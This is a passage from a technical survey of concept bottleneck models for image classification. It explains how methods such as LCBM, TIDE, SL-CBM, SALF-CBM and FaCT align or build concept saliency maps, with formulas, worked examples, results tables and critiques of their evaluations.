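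$$\lambda\sum_{n}\sum_{j}\sum_{d}\Big(A^{(j)}_{nd}\,\frac{\partial z_j(x_n)}{\partial x_{nd}}\Big)^2,$$

where $z_j$ is the concept's logit. On CUB, 5,994 training images and 112 concepts would require about 670,000 masks, although concepts that describe the same part could share one. Training would also have to compute a gradient map for every concept, then differentiate those maps with respect to the weights.

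Jeon and colleagues avoid both problems in their locality-aware concept bottleneck model (LCBM). They generate the targets automatically and compare maps on the last feature grid instead of on the pixels. Maps on that grid take little compute because the concept layer is linear.

### How LCBM makes its target maps

LCBM is a label-free CBM. GPT-4o supplies concepts made of an attribute and a part, such as "striped blue wing". A ResNet-50 turns a bird photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors $F_{hw}$. A linear layer computes the concept logits from the average of these vectors, and another computes the class.

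For each grid position, Jeon and colleagues also crop an overlapping patch of 56 by 56 pixels from the photograph. CLIP rates how well the patch matches each concept phrase. These ratings are too coarse to serve directly as the target, so they only guide the learning of prototypes. A prototype $p_k$ is a learned vector that should resemble the network's features wherever concept $k$ appears. The map of concept $k$ is then the cosine similarity between its prototype and each position:

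$$M^0_{hw,k} = \cos(F_{hw},\,p_k).$$

An additional classification task trains the prototypes. At each grid position, the model uses CLIP's ratings to select seven candidate concepts. It mixes their prototypes, giving more weight to those that resemble the local features, then averages the mixtures over the grid and predicts the species from that average. Each prototype therefore comes to represent features that help identify the species in patches where CLIP rates its concept as likely.

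The final target is sparser because each position keeps the values of only the three most similar of the seven prototypes. The other four values are set so low that they become zero when a softmax rescales each concept's map to sum to 1.

The targets depend on the species labels, so they can contain shortcuts. If CLIP often rates "striped tail" highly on patches of the head, the prototype for "striped tail" may learn head features, which help identify the species. Jeon and colleagues checked the prototypes against annotated boxes and found that, for most concepts, the best-matching position lay inside the correct box. In a separate check on birds, they examined the ten prototypes most similar to the position of each annotated part. In 66% of cases, at least one of the ten was for the correct part. They acknowledge that their model inherits CLIP's biases.

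### What the loss compares

The map that training adjusts is the influence map

$$V_{k,hw} = \sum_{d} F_{hw,d}\;\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h',w'}\frac{\partial l_k}{\partial F_{h'w',d}},$$

where $l_k$ is the logit of concept $k$, $d$ runs over the feature channels, and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid. With average pooling and a linear concept layer with weights $W_{kd}$ and a constant $b_k$, each of these derivatives equals $W_{kd}/HW$, so

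$$V_{k,hw} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_d W_{kd}\,F_{hw,d}, \qquad \sum_{h,w}V_{k,hw} = l_k - b_k.$$

Like Aysel and colleagues' maps for post-hoc CBMs, the influence map splits the concept logit exactly among the positions, except for the constant $b_k$.

Jeon and colleagues apply a softmax to this map and to the target, and measure the distance between the results with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

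$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V_k\,\|\,M_k\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(v\,\|\,m) = \sum_i v_i\ln\frac{v_i}{m_i}.$$

For a grid with three positions, an influence map of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a target of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) give

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} = -0.168+0.122+0.139 = 0.092.$$

The loss is zero only if the two maps are identical. It penalizes influence in the wrong place more than missing influence in the right place. If the target drops from 0.1 to 0.01 at the last position and rises to 0.79 at the first, the loss for the same influence map increases to 0.49. Swapping this new target with the influence map gives a loss of only 0.25. The penalty of Ross and colleagues is similar in this respect, as it applies only outside the relevant area.

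The alignment loss does not fix the overall level of the concept score, because a softmax ignores any constant added to all positions. For example, influence maps of (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1) incur the same loss, but if $b_k$ is zero, their logits are 3 and 0, which correspond to concept scores of 0.95 and 0.50. The rest of LCBM's training objective consists of the two species losses. No term compares a concept score with a label for that concept, so whether the model scores a concept as present depends largely on what helps it predict the species.

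The loss also doesn't constrain where the information at a position came from, and each position can draw on most or all of the image. A network could satisfy the loss by carrying information about the head to the wing's position and reading it out there. The influence map would then be bright on the wing even though the score still depended on the head.

### What LCBM achieves

Jeon and colleagues compared LCBM with the label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues on four datasets. In the table, the value before each arrow is for the label-free CBM and the value after it is for LCBM. The last column shows how far a concept's score falls, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the concept's annotated box is blanked out.

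| Dataset | Class accuracy (%) | Inclusion (%) | Mean IoU (%) | Coverage, or REP (%) | Fall in score after blanking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 73.2 → 75.2 | 65.3 → 72.4 | 28.3 → 29.7 | 37.6 → 51.2 | 0.110 → 0.177 |
| Animals (ImageNet) | 83.6 → 83.6 | 56.9 → 82.4 | 26.3 → 28.6 | 40.8 → 70.1 | 0.059 → 0.098 |
| Cars | 70.2 → 79.3 | 38.3 → 71.6 | 18.2 → 30.4 | 26.8 → 53.2 | 0.037 → 0.156 |
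| Skin diseases | 47.7 → 50.2 | 86.6 → 84.6 | 35.3 → 36.9 | 46.0 → 49.9 | 0.164 → 0.273 |

Localisation improved without reducing accuracy relative to this baseline, though an ordinary ResNet-50 was still about 3 points more accurate on birds and 4 on cars.

The inclusion, IoU and coverage columns measure a map that LCBM was trained to control, so they aren't an independent test. Jeon and colleagues computed them from Grad-CAM maps of the last convolutional block, which here equal $V$ with its negative values set to zero, up to a constant factor. The columns show that on new images this map stays closer to the right place than the map from the label-free CBM, which received no such training.

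As with the bird results, part of the improvement comes from larger highlighted areas. For animals, the formula linking coverage and IoU suggests that the highlighted area grew from about the size of the box to twice that size. The share of it inside the box would have fallen from 0.43 to 0.33.

A further test used CUB's own annotations for all the photographs instead of GPT-4o's judgements. LCBM did better here, raising coverage from 42.1% to 54.0% and IoU from 29.7% to 35.4%. By the same calculation, about half of the highlighted area lay inside the right region for both models, so LCBM found more of each part without a larger share of its highlighting falling outside it.

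Blanking out the box tests the network more directly than reading the trained map, because it changes the image. LCBM's scores fell further on all four datasets, which suggests that the network came to depend more on the region. On birds, however, its scores kept 79% of their value on average, compared with 87% for the label-free CBM. Apparently, most of the evidence for a concept remained elsewhere in the image, or much of the score was constant.

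The test has no control in which an unrelated region is blanked out. Raman and colleagues found that bird concept scores moved almost as much when an unrelated part was covered as when the relevant part was, so some of LCBM's larger falls may reflect greater sensitivity to any black rectangle. The models also differ in more than the loss. Jeon and colleagues trained all of LCBM's layers together, while the label-free CBM trained only linear layers on top of a fixed network. Jeon and colleagues also chose LCBM's settings partly for the quality of its explanations, but chose the baselines' settings for accuracy alone. Training LCBM with and without the localisation loss would isolate the effect, but their main ablation varies only the patch size and the number of prototypes kept. Reducing the patches from 56 to 32 pixels lowered coverage on birds from 51% to 44%, probably because such a small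 patch doesn't show enough for CLIP to identify the body part.

### Target maps from an image generator

*TIDE* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi) uses alignment to help a classifier trained on a single domain, such as photographs, recognise the same classes in others, such as sketches and cartoons. A cat's whiskers and ears appear in all of these domains, so a network that relies on such concepts should do better than one that relies on texture or background.

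No suitable dataset had maps of these concepts, so Agarwal and colleagues generated them. GPT-3.5 lists the concepts for each class, and a text-to-image diffusion model generates an example image from a prompt such as "a photo of a cat with its whiskers, ears, eyes". The model's cross-attention layers link each word to areas of the image, which gives a map for "whiskers". A matching method then compares the diffusion model's features of this image with those of real images, pixel by pixel, and transfers the map to the corresponding places. One generated image per class is enough to annotate the whole training set.

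The concept saliency alignment loss is the average squared distance between the network's Grad-CAM map $S^k_x$ for each concept and the transferred map $G^k_x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSA}} = \frac{1}{|K_c|}\sum_{k\in K_c}\big\lVert S^k_x - G^k_x\big\rVert_2^2.$$

$K_c$ contains only the concepts that matter for class $c$. To find them, Agarwal and colleagues train an ordinary classifier and keep the concepts whose regions overlap sufficiently with its class maps. This could build the classifier's biases into the target. If its class maps mostly highlight the head, $K_c$ will consist mainly of head concepts.

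Another loss compares features instead of maps. It adds up the network's features inside the transferred map of a concept, which gives a vector $f^k_x$. It then requires this vector to be closer to that of an altered version $x^+$ of the same image than to that of a different concept $k'$ in another image $x^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LCC}} = \max\big(0,\; d(f^k_x, f^k_{x^+}) - d(f^k_x, f^{k'}_{x^-}) + 1\big).$$

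If the two distances are 0.9 and 1.2, the loss is 0.7. If they are 0.4 and 2.0, it is zero.

The trained network can also correct its own predictions. Agarwal and colleagues store the average features of each concept. If the features that support a prediction don't resemble the stored ones, the method hides the area that the class map highlights and predicts again, up to ten times.

With all its parts, the method was 8 to 16 points more accurate on unseen domains than the next best method on each of four benchmarks. On one of them, PACS, Agarwal and colleagues added the parts one at a time:

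| Training | Average accuracy on unseen domains (%) |
|---|---|
| Class labels only | 49.4 |
| With concept labels | 49.7 |
| With the saliency alignment loss | 49.9 |
| With the feature loss | 73.7 |
| With correction at test time | 80.0 |

The saliency alignment loss added only 0.2 points, while the feature loss added almost 24. The transferred maps still matter because the feature loss uses them to select the features it compares. The gain seems to come from training the network to represent an eye similarly in different versions of an image, rather than from making its map point at the eye. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the later correction needs the alignment loss because it relies on the network's own concept maps. That is plausible, but the table can't confirm it because no row removes only the alignment loss.

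Higher class accuracy doesn't show that the class prediction uses the concepts either. In TIDE, which isn't a CBM, separate layers predict the class and the concepts from shared features, so the network could locate a cat's whiskers perfectly without using them to recognise the cat.

### Alignment for sketches and for vision-language models

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses concept maps to produce an explanatory drawing. A CBM predicts concepts such as "nose wrinkler" and uses them to predict a facial expression. The method makes a Grad-CAM map for each concept, and a training loss penalizes salient pixels far from the concept's location. It then adds up the maps, weighted by how much each concept matters for the expression, and draws the lines that the combined map highlights.

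For skin lesions, the target maps come from simple rules. The map for asymmetry marks the pixels where the lesion and its mirror image don't overlap. The map for diameter marks the lesion's outline, although a network could just as well estimate the size from the interior. In such a case, the loss penalises legitimate ways of detecting the concept that differ from the target.

In a study with 176 participants who saw each picture for a fraction of a second, the sketches conveyed facial expressions and their concepts much better than plain saliency maps. This supports using sketches, but it doesn't show that the alignment penalty helped, because the sketches differ from saliency maps in many other ways.

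*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the overlap between map and region as a reward. Its models write out a chain of reasoning before answering questions about images. For each answer, the method computes how much every part of the image contributed to it through the reasoning text. The reward is the share of this saliency that falls inside a box people drew around the relevant area. An answer also gets 1 point for being correct and 1 for having the right format.

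The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples eight answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose two answers are correct and well formatted, with 20% and 60% of their saliency in the box. They receive 2.2 and 2.6 points, so training favours the second. A wrong answer can get at most 2 points, however good its map is. Unlike the losses above, this procedure doesn't require the gradient of the map. The map must be quick to compute, however, and Gong and colleagues concede that their fast method may be less faithful than slower ones. When they tested the method before the training by deleting or restoring the highlighted pixels, it did about as well as or better than six alternatives.

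With a model of 7 billion parameters, the average share of saliency in the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1%. Most of this increase can't be credited to the saliency reward, because the same training without it already reached 25.3%. The measure is also identical to the reward, so the result shows only that the effect carries over to new questions from the same dataset. It also doesn't account for how much the image contributed in total, so an answer based almost entirely on the text could still get the full reward if the little it took from the image came from inside the box.

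Accuracy on other benchmarks is a more independent test. The saliency reward raised average accuracy across nine benchmarks by 1.5%, and a model trained with that reward alone came within 0.6% of the full version. Directing a model towards the relevant area therefore seems to help it answer questions, but higher accuracy doesn't prove that its maps have become more faithful.

### Aligning the scores instead of the maps

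Some losses correct only the concept scores, not the maps. The label-free CBM does this, using CLIP's ratings as the target. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj et al., 2024) found that CLIP often links expert-defined concepts to the wrong images, even when a classifier built on its scores is accurate. The paper's contrastive semi-supervised method (CSS) makes concept scores more similar for images of the same class and less similar for images of different classes. It also uses a small number of images with human concept labels to match the scores to the right concepts.

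This needs far fewer labels than a standard CBM and no masks. However, pulling the scores of all blue jays together has a similar effect to class-level labels, because it encourages the same score whether a bird's wing is visible or hidden. A loss on the scores also doesn't determine which pixels they come from.

The comparison by Jeon and colleagues includes VLG-CBM, a model that shows how much the two goals can differ. VLG-CBM runs an object detector on the training images and uses its boxes to decide which concepts are present. It then trains the concept scores on these yes-or-no labels, without using the positions of the boxes. Precision in the table covers the ten concepts that contribute most to the predicted species, and is the share of them that GPT-4o judged to be in the photograph.

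| Model (birds) | Precision (%) | Inclusion (%) | Mean IoU (%) | Coverage (%) | Fall in score after blanking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 44.7 | 65.3 | 28.3 | 37.6 | 0.110 |
| VLG-CBM | 68.2 | 53.8 | 22.7 | 30.6 | 0.086 |
| LCBM | 76.6 | 72.4 | 29.7 | 51.2 | 0.177 |

VLG-CBM was much better than the label-free CBM at identifying which concepts are present but worse at locating them. Its inclusion was lower on all four datasets, and its scores changed less after blanking on all of them except cars. We would expect this if better labels trained the network to infer concepts more accurately but not to use the image regions where they appear.

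LCBM did best on both measures for birds, even though it has no loss on the concept scores. GPT-4o was told to be lenient and count partial matches, which inflates every model's precision. With CUB's human annotations, the three figures were 23.7%, 55.2% and 62.8%, so the order stayed the same.

### Targets, costs and tests

The methods differ most in who or what decides where a network should look, and in whether anyone tested the result by other means.

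| Method | What training aligns | Source of the target | Main cost | Does the test resemble the training signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Class gradients, kept small inside a mask of irrelevant inputs | A person, or a known decoy | Masks for some of the images | No: accuracy after the decoy stops working |
| Jeon and colleagues | Influence map of each concept | CLIP and learned prototypes | CLIP ratings for 49 patches per image, training of all layers | Overlap: yes. Blanking: no |
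| Agarwal and colleagues | Grad-CAM map of each concept | A language model and an image generator | One generated image per class, matching for every training image | No: accuracy on unseen domains |
| Zhang and colleagues | Grad-CAM map of each concept | For skin lesions, hand-written rules | Lesion outlines and a rule for each concept | No: how well people read the sketches |
| Gong and colleagues | Share of saliency in a box | Human annotators | 8,080 questions with boxes, eight sampled answers for each | Saliency share: yes. Benchmark accuracy: no |
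| VLG-CBM | Concept scores | An object detector | Running the detector on the training images | Precision: partly. Location: no |
| Selvaraj and colleagues | Concept scores | A few human concept labels | Labelling those images | Concept accuracy: yes |

Automatic targets save labour but include the mistakes of the models that produce them. If CLIP confuses the wing with the back, training with an alignment loss based on its targets will reproduce that confusion, and an overlap test that also uses CLIP would not reveal it. Jeon and colleagues avoid this problem by testing against annotated boxes, but such tests still measure only the map.

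A test that differs from the training signal may still not measure grounding. TIDE's accuracy gains and the readability of the sketches can both be explained without the alignment loss. The digits with grey squares come closest to a decisive test, because the researchers knew the wrong evidence in advance and could make it useless. An equivalent test for concepts would involve training a bird model with an alignment loss, then testing it on birds whose wings and heads no longer match, such as the generated images of Bader and colleagues. It would also need a second model trained on randomly placed targets, to separate the effect of targeting the right regions from the effect of penalizing the maps at all.

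## Can a network be built so that the concept map is part of the prediction?

A network can compute each concept score from a map, which makes the map part of the prediction and removes the need for a separate saliency method to reconstruct it. Designs of this kind from 2024 to 2026 usually lose less than 3 percentage points of accuracy. But in most of them the map is exact only for the last feature grid, and a cell of that grid can depend on pixels from the whole image. The map can also highlight the wrong body part.

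### Scores that are sums of maps

In the simplest version, the network produces a map $S_j$ for each concept $j$ on a grid of $H$ by $W$ cells, averages it to get the concept score, and takes a weighted sum of the scores:

$$\hat{c}_j = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} S_{j,hw}, \qquad y = b + \sum_j w_j\hat{c}_j = b + \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\Big(\sum_j w_j S_{j,hw}\Big).$$

The bracketed term on the right is a class map, so the concept maps add up to it by construction. Two concepts can still cancel each other in a cell, but a user who has all the maps and weights can see this.

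In many ordinary concept bottleneck models (CBMs), the concept map is already part of the prediction. These models apply a linear concept layer after average pooling, so each concept score can be divided exactly among positions, as in the maps of Aysel and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues. A new design therefore has to add something, such as training that acts on the maps or a closer link between each map cell and the pixels beneath it. The small-patch networks in the bird audit by Saralajew and colleagues provide such a link by limiting each cell's input to a small patch of the image.

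### Prototypes and three alignment modules

Huang and colleagues, who introduced a prototype network in 2024, blamed average pooling for poorly located concepts because it mixes features from all over the bird. In their example, an ordinary CBM gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, which fell only to 82.7% after they removed the head from the picture.

Their network instead has 2,000 prototypes, learned vectors that each stand for a local pattern. It compares each prototype with every cell of the feature grid and keeps only the best match, so each prototype's activation comes from a single cell. A linear layer turns the 2,000 activations into concept scores, and another layer predicts the species.

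Three additional losses try to keep the maps in the right place:

- Cross-layer alignment compares the last feature grid with an earlier one, whose cells see less of the image. If two positions look alike in the early layer, they should look alike in the last layer too. The loss makes this comparison for single cells and for 2-by-2 windows.
- Cross-image alignment flips or rotates the image and requires the features to flip or rotate with it.
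- Prediction alignment works on the centres of the concept maps. It pulls the centres together for concepts about the same body part and pushes them apart for concepts about different parts.

The cross-image loss can't rule out every displacement. A network that copied information from the head to the wing's position would still satisfy it, because in a flipped photograph the copy would flip along with the bird. The cross-layer loss discourages this copying, since early features of a wing don't resemble those of a head.

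Huang and colleagues trained without annotated locations, but prediction alignment does require information about which concepts belong to the same part. It doesn't use the part's location, so its value would stay the same if all the wing maps were swapped with all the head maps. Only the concept labels can distinguish the correct arrangement from the swapped one, and class-level labels do so weakly.

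The trustworthiness score, averaged over the eight pretrained networks in the benchmark, was 19% for the original CBM and 41% for the prototype network without the extra losses. Cross-layer alignment raised it to 45%, prediction alignment to 55% and cross-image alignment to 59%. Species accuracy ranged from 1.2 points below to 0.6 points above that of an ordinary network. Of the three losses, the one that directly moves the centres of the maps produced the largest gain, so part of the improvement may reflect changes in the maps more than in the evidence the network uses.

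Huang and colleagues also blacked out the relevant body part. This made the concept predictions less accurate, and the drop was larger when the network had been trained with the three losses, which suggests that the losses made it depend more on the right region. The paper doesn't report a control in which an unrelated part is blacked out.

The concept map is also less exact than one would expect from the design. For each concept, it is the unweighted average of the maps of the ten prototypes with the largest weights, while the score uses all 2,000. Suppose, as the design allows, that every prototype has an activation of 1, the top ten have weights of 0.5, and the other 1,990 have weights of 0.01. The top ten then contribute 5 points to the score, and the rest contribute 19.9, which the map omits.

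### How SL-CBM makes its maps

*SL-CBM*, the model whose class map is a weighted sum of concept maps, processes features from a pretrained network in two branches. One branch keeps the grid and uses a 1-by-1 convolution, which applies the same linear layer to every cell, to turn the features into one map per concept. The other branch measures how similar a summary of the whole image is to each concept, which gives one number per concept. A cross-attention module, which lets one set of values select and weight information from another, combines the maps and numbers into the concept scores. A linear layer then predicts the class.

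Training minimises a weighted sum of four loss terms.

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$, is the usual class error. The second term, $\mathcal{L}_{ca}$, applies a softmax to both the concept scores and the true concept labels, then compares the results. If 4 of 18 concepts are present, the softmax turns the true labels into 0.109 for each present concept and 0.040 for each absent one. The second term is zero when every present concept scores exactly 1 more than every absent one, regardless of the overall level of the scores.

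The third term, $\mathcal{L}_e$, penalises entropy, a measure of how evenly values are spread. As the formula stands, it applies to the concepts within each cell. A cell divided equally between two concepts has an entropy of 0.69, and one divided 90 to 10 has 0.33, so the loss tends to concentrate each cell's values on a few concepts. It doesn't directly prevent the same concept from dominating every cell. *DisParQ* (2026) has a stricter rule for concepts that it learns without labels. It selects 16 concepts for an image from a bank of 1,024 and assigns each location to exactly one of them.

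The last term, $\mathcal{L}_c$, makes concept scores more similar within a class and less similar between classes, as in the CSS method of Selvaraj and colleagues. This term is optional, and the main experiments do not use it.

The cross-attention weakens the claim that the maps are part of the prediction. The classifier applies its weights to the scores that come out of the cross-attention, whereas the class map applies the same weights to the concept maps that went in. The prediction and the class map agree only if the scores are still simple averages of the maps. The whole-image similarities also affect the scores but have no map, so a "tail" score could be high because the whole-image summary identifies the species, even if the "tail" map is blank.

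*SL-CBM* treats a poor map for "tail" as a sign that the model failed to learn the concept in that image. That inference is safe only if the map determines the concept score. One could test this by keeping an image's maps and replacing its similarities with those of another image. The less the concept scores changed, the stronger the evidence would be that the maps determine them.

### Mixed results for SL-CBM

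RIVAL-10 contains about 26,000 photographs of ten classes, with outlines for 18 attributes such as "horn" and "tail". The first two overlap columns are for the concept maps, and the last two are for masking the image with its own concept maps.

| Model (RIVAL-10, all in %) | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | IoU | Compact IoU | Average drop | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, transformer | 40.0 | 90.2 | 4.7 | 13.9 | 0.6 | 9.7 |
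| CSS | 85.7 | 98.7 | 17.1 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| SL-CBM | 90.2 | 99.1 | 16.2 | 44.6 | 3.7 | 13.4 |

Concept accuracy here is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring concepts that are present, where $k$ is the true number of concepts present. The model therefore doesn't have to predict how many concepts there are, which makes its accuracy hard to compare with figures for other CBMs.

SL-CBM has the best concept accuracy and compact IoU, but CSS has a slightly higher IoU and a higher Dice score (25.8% against 24.4%). The paper's claim that SL-CBM surpasses the other methods when outlines are available is therefore too strong. If the averages described one typical image, SL-CBM would highlight an area 0.46 times the size of the region and cover 20% of it, while CSS would highlight an area 0.59 times its size and cover 23%. SL-CBM's maps seem smaller and more precise, but they miss slightly more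 of the concept.

Weighting the overlap scores by classification accuracy changes little for these two models. Dividing by class accuracy to undo the weighting leaves CSS ahead, with an IoU of 17.4% compared with 16.4% for SL-CBM. CSS would also stay ahead if the weights were the concept accuracies.

The overlap values printed for the class maps are almost certainly fractions, although the caption calls all values percentages. They run from 0.00 to 0.47, and a compact IoU of 0.47% would mean that fewer than one highlighted pixel in 200 was on the object, much worse than a random map on photographs with one main object. As fractions, the values give SL-CBM's class map an IoU of 14%, compared with 9% for a post-hoc CBM on a convolutional network, and a compact IoU of 47%, only slightly above the post-hoc CBM's 45%.

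All the rival maps came from Grad-CAM, which may itself work poorly on transformers, while SL-CBM supplied its own.

On CUB, with a small convolutional network, SL-CBM predicted 83.7% of concepts correctly, compared with 69.4% for the post-hoc CBM and 59.2% for CSS. Its species accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 58.9% and 51.2%. When the classifier could use only five concepts, SL-CBM's accuracy was 38.0%, about twice that of either other method. Results on the masking tests were again mixed: SL-CBM had the best average drop and gain, but CSS had a higher average increase (57.5% compared with 49.9%). None of these tests compared the bird maps with body parts, so they don't show whether the map for a wing concept highlights the wing.

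### What the ablations and interventions can explain

The ablations in *SL-CBM* vary the weights of two loss terms, one contrastive and one based on entropy. Adding the contrastive term made class accuracy, IoU and Dice less stable, while concept accuracy and compact IoU stayed about the same. Without it, the maps highlighted larger areas. A very large entropy weight made the maps so sparse that the model learned poorly, and a weight of 5 gave the best compromise. *SL-CBM* concludes that the contrastive term is essential, even though the default setting switches it off. These experiments also keep the cross-attention and the separate map branch, so they can't measure how much either contributes.

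In the intervention tests, the researchers replaced predicted bird concepts with their true values, up to 110 at a time. They replaced the concepts in random order and in several ranked orders, such as by how uncertain the prediction was. Only SL-CBM's species predictions improved, while those of the post-hoc CBM and CSS got worse.

*SL-CBM* attributes the difference to better locality, but the scale of the scores is a simpler explanation, at least for the post-hoc CBM. Its concept scores are projections onto a direction and need not be near 0 or 1, so overwriting them with 0 or 1 can give the classifier inputs unlike any it saw in training. SL-CBM's concept loss trains the scores of present and absent concepts to differ by exactly 1, as the true values do. Rescaling the true values to each model's usual range before inserting them would show whether locality plays any role. Ranking concepts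 by their average gain, the measure closest to locality, was of limited use in choosing which ones to correct.

### SALF-CBM and the red circles

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, kept closer to the simple equation. Their spatially-aware and label-free CBM (SALF-CBM) applies a 1-by-1 convolution without a constant term to the features of a pretrained network, computes concept scores solely by pooling the resulting concept maps, and predicts the class from those scores with a sparse linear layer.

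The training targets come from CLIP. For every training image, CLIP scored how well 49 versions fit each concept, each version with a red circle of radius 32 pixels at a different position. Earlier work had found that CLIP's output depends especially on what a red circle surrounds. CLIP still processes the rest of the picture, however, so it might give "striped tail" a high score for a circle around the head of a species with a striped tail.

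The loss also doesn't directly require the map for "red" to be brighter on a red wing than on the head within one photograph. For each concept and position, it collects the map's values over all training images and compares their pattern with that of CLIP's ratings, after subtracting the mean from both. This trains the map to distinguish images with a red patch at that position from images without one, but adding 5 to the map's value at that position in every image would leave the loss unchanged. The convolution uses the same weights at every position, which limits such shifts but doesn't rule them out.

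The accuracy figures are good. The sparse rows use only a few concepts per class.

| Accuracy (%) | Birds | Scenes (Places365) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, sparse last layer | 76.0 | 38.5 | 74.4 |
| Label-free CBM, sparse | 74.3 | 43.7 | 72.0 |
| SALF-CBM, sparse | 74.4 | 46.7 | 75.3 |
| Ordinary network, full last layer | 76.7 | 48.6 | 76.1 |
| SALF-CBM, full last layer | 76.2 | 49.4 | 76.3 |

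Benou and Riklin Raviv tested the maps on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. SALF-CBM reached a mean IoU of 58.3%, compared with 55.8% for the best of six saliency methods and 53.3% for Grad-CAM, although one of the six did better on average precision. For this test they trained a model whose concepts were the classes themselves, such as "an image of a goose". The result shows that the maps can find a whole goose, which is easier than finding its beak. In a separate study, people looked at images that strongly activated a concept and rated how well its name fit. They rated SALF-CBM's concept names as more fitting than automatic names for an ordinary network's neurons. This study did not test whether the maps put concepts in the right locations.

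Users can also edit the maps. When the model mistook a traffic light for a parking meter, raising the maps for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" by 1 within the traffic light's area corrected the prediction. But if pooling averages each map, only the map's total affects the prediction, and the same increase over an equal area of sky would have had the same effect. The edit therefore shows that the concepts influence the predicted class, but it doesn't show that their position matters.

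*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) argues that SALF-CBM doesn't directly show how much each region contributes to the prediction. This is easy to fix with average pooling, because multiplying each concept map by its class weight gives those contributions. The transformer version is harder to fix because it adds the network's summary of the whole image to every cell's features. The summary raises or lowers a concept's score by the same amount in every cell, so that part of the score can't be attributed to any particular region.

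### Tracing concepts to pixels in FaCT

The designs so far stop at the feature grid. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, continued the exact sum down to the pixels by using B-cos layers, which replace the usual layers of the network. A B-cos unit with a weight vector $\hat{w}$ of length 1 computes

$$f(x) = |\cos(x,\hat{w})|^{B-1}\;\hat{w}^{\top}x.$$

The layer has no added constant, so for any given input its output is a weighted sum of that input. The output of a stack of such layers is again a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that depend on the image.

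For example, if $B=2$, $\hat{w} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (4, 3)$, then $\hat{w}^{\top}x$ is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is their product, 4.608. Each input contributes 2.304, and the two contributions add up exactly to the output.

FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder between two of these layers. This small network rewrites the features at each position as a combination of a few directions, usually 16 or 32, from a learned set of 8,192 or 16,384. Each direction counts as a concept. The later layers receive only the rewritten features, so no information bypasses the concepts. Every class score is then a sum of concept contributions, and every concept activation is a sum of pixel contributions. In a picture of a school bus, a concept for yellow supplied 4.3% of the class score.

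Even when the contributions sum exactly to the output, they don't predict how much the output will change when an input or concept is removed. In the example, setting the second input to zero also changes the cosine, to 0.6, and the output falls by 3.17 to 1.44, although that input contributed only 2.30. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore tested the concept contributions by deleting concepts in order of importance. Class scores and accuracy fell faster than with two established importance measures, so the contributions are a better guide to the effect of removal, though not an exact one.

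The deletion test also showed that a few concepts were active in every image, and deleting them made accuracy collapse. They probably encode average features needed to reconstruct any image, so part of each explanation is not specific to the image being explained. The contributions still beat the other measures when these concepts were exempt from deletion.

FaCT learns its concepts without labels, so there is no annotated "red wing" with which to compare a map. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues instead measure whether a concept highlights similar things in different images. They take the features of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and average them over an image $I$, weighted by the concept's map, to get a vector $\mathcal{E}^k(I)$. With $S^{k,I}$ as concept $k$'s activation on image $I$, scaled to sum to 1 over all images, the consistency is

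$$\sum_{I\neq J} S^{k,I}S^{k,J}\cos\big(\mathcal{E}^k(I),\mathcal{E}^k(J)\big).$$

The C²-score is the average consistency of all concepts minus the consistency of a concept with random maps. The subtraction matters when a method has separate concepts for each class, because random maps score about 0.40 within a class but almost zero across all of ImageNet.

In one comparison, the C²-score rose from 0.09 for the single channels of a B-cos network to 0.37 for FaCT. Accuracy on ImageNet dropped by less than 3% compared with the same network without the autoencoder. On birds, the score in the last block rose from 0.32 to 0.58, and accuracy dropped by less than 1%. But the C²-score can't detect the fault in the bird audit, since a concept that always relied on the head would be highly consistent.

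Thirty-eight volunteers rated concepts for interpretability from 1 to 5. They found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than single channels, and each participant's ratings correlated positively with the C²-score, strongly for 20 of them. Early-layer concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without pixel maps were rated about 0.5 higher when the maps were shown next to the example images. Some of the increase may be chance, because concepts selected for low ratings tend to do better when other people rate them.

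Names for the concepts have to come from outside the network. An automatic method based on CLIP named one concept "balls" and another "jerseys", which fit the pictures. But it named a concept for people's limbs "flexible", which would give a user an exact map with a misleading label.

### Hiding the rest of the image

Prototype-grounded concept models (PGCMs) ensure locality by removing pixels (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026, *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*). A segmentation network first cuts the image into parts, which for faces are skin, hair, lips and nose. The model compares each part with a set of learned prototypes, takes the concepts from the prototypes that match best, and predicts the class from yes-or-no concept values.

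For a given mask, pixels outside the hair can't affect the concepts the model predicts from the hair. They can still affect the mask, because the segmentation network takes the whole face as input. The model also produces no finer map within a part.

Each prototype is also a picture, because halfway through training the closest part of a real image replaces it. The model computes the prototype's internal vector from that picture, so the prototype can't contain anything the picture doesn't. A table lists every prototype with its concepts, such as a patch of hair with "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair". Users can therefore check what the model accepts as evidence for a concept in general, which a saliency map for one photograph can't show.

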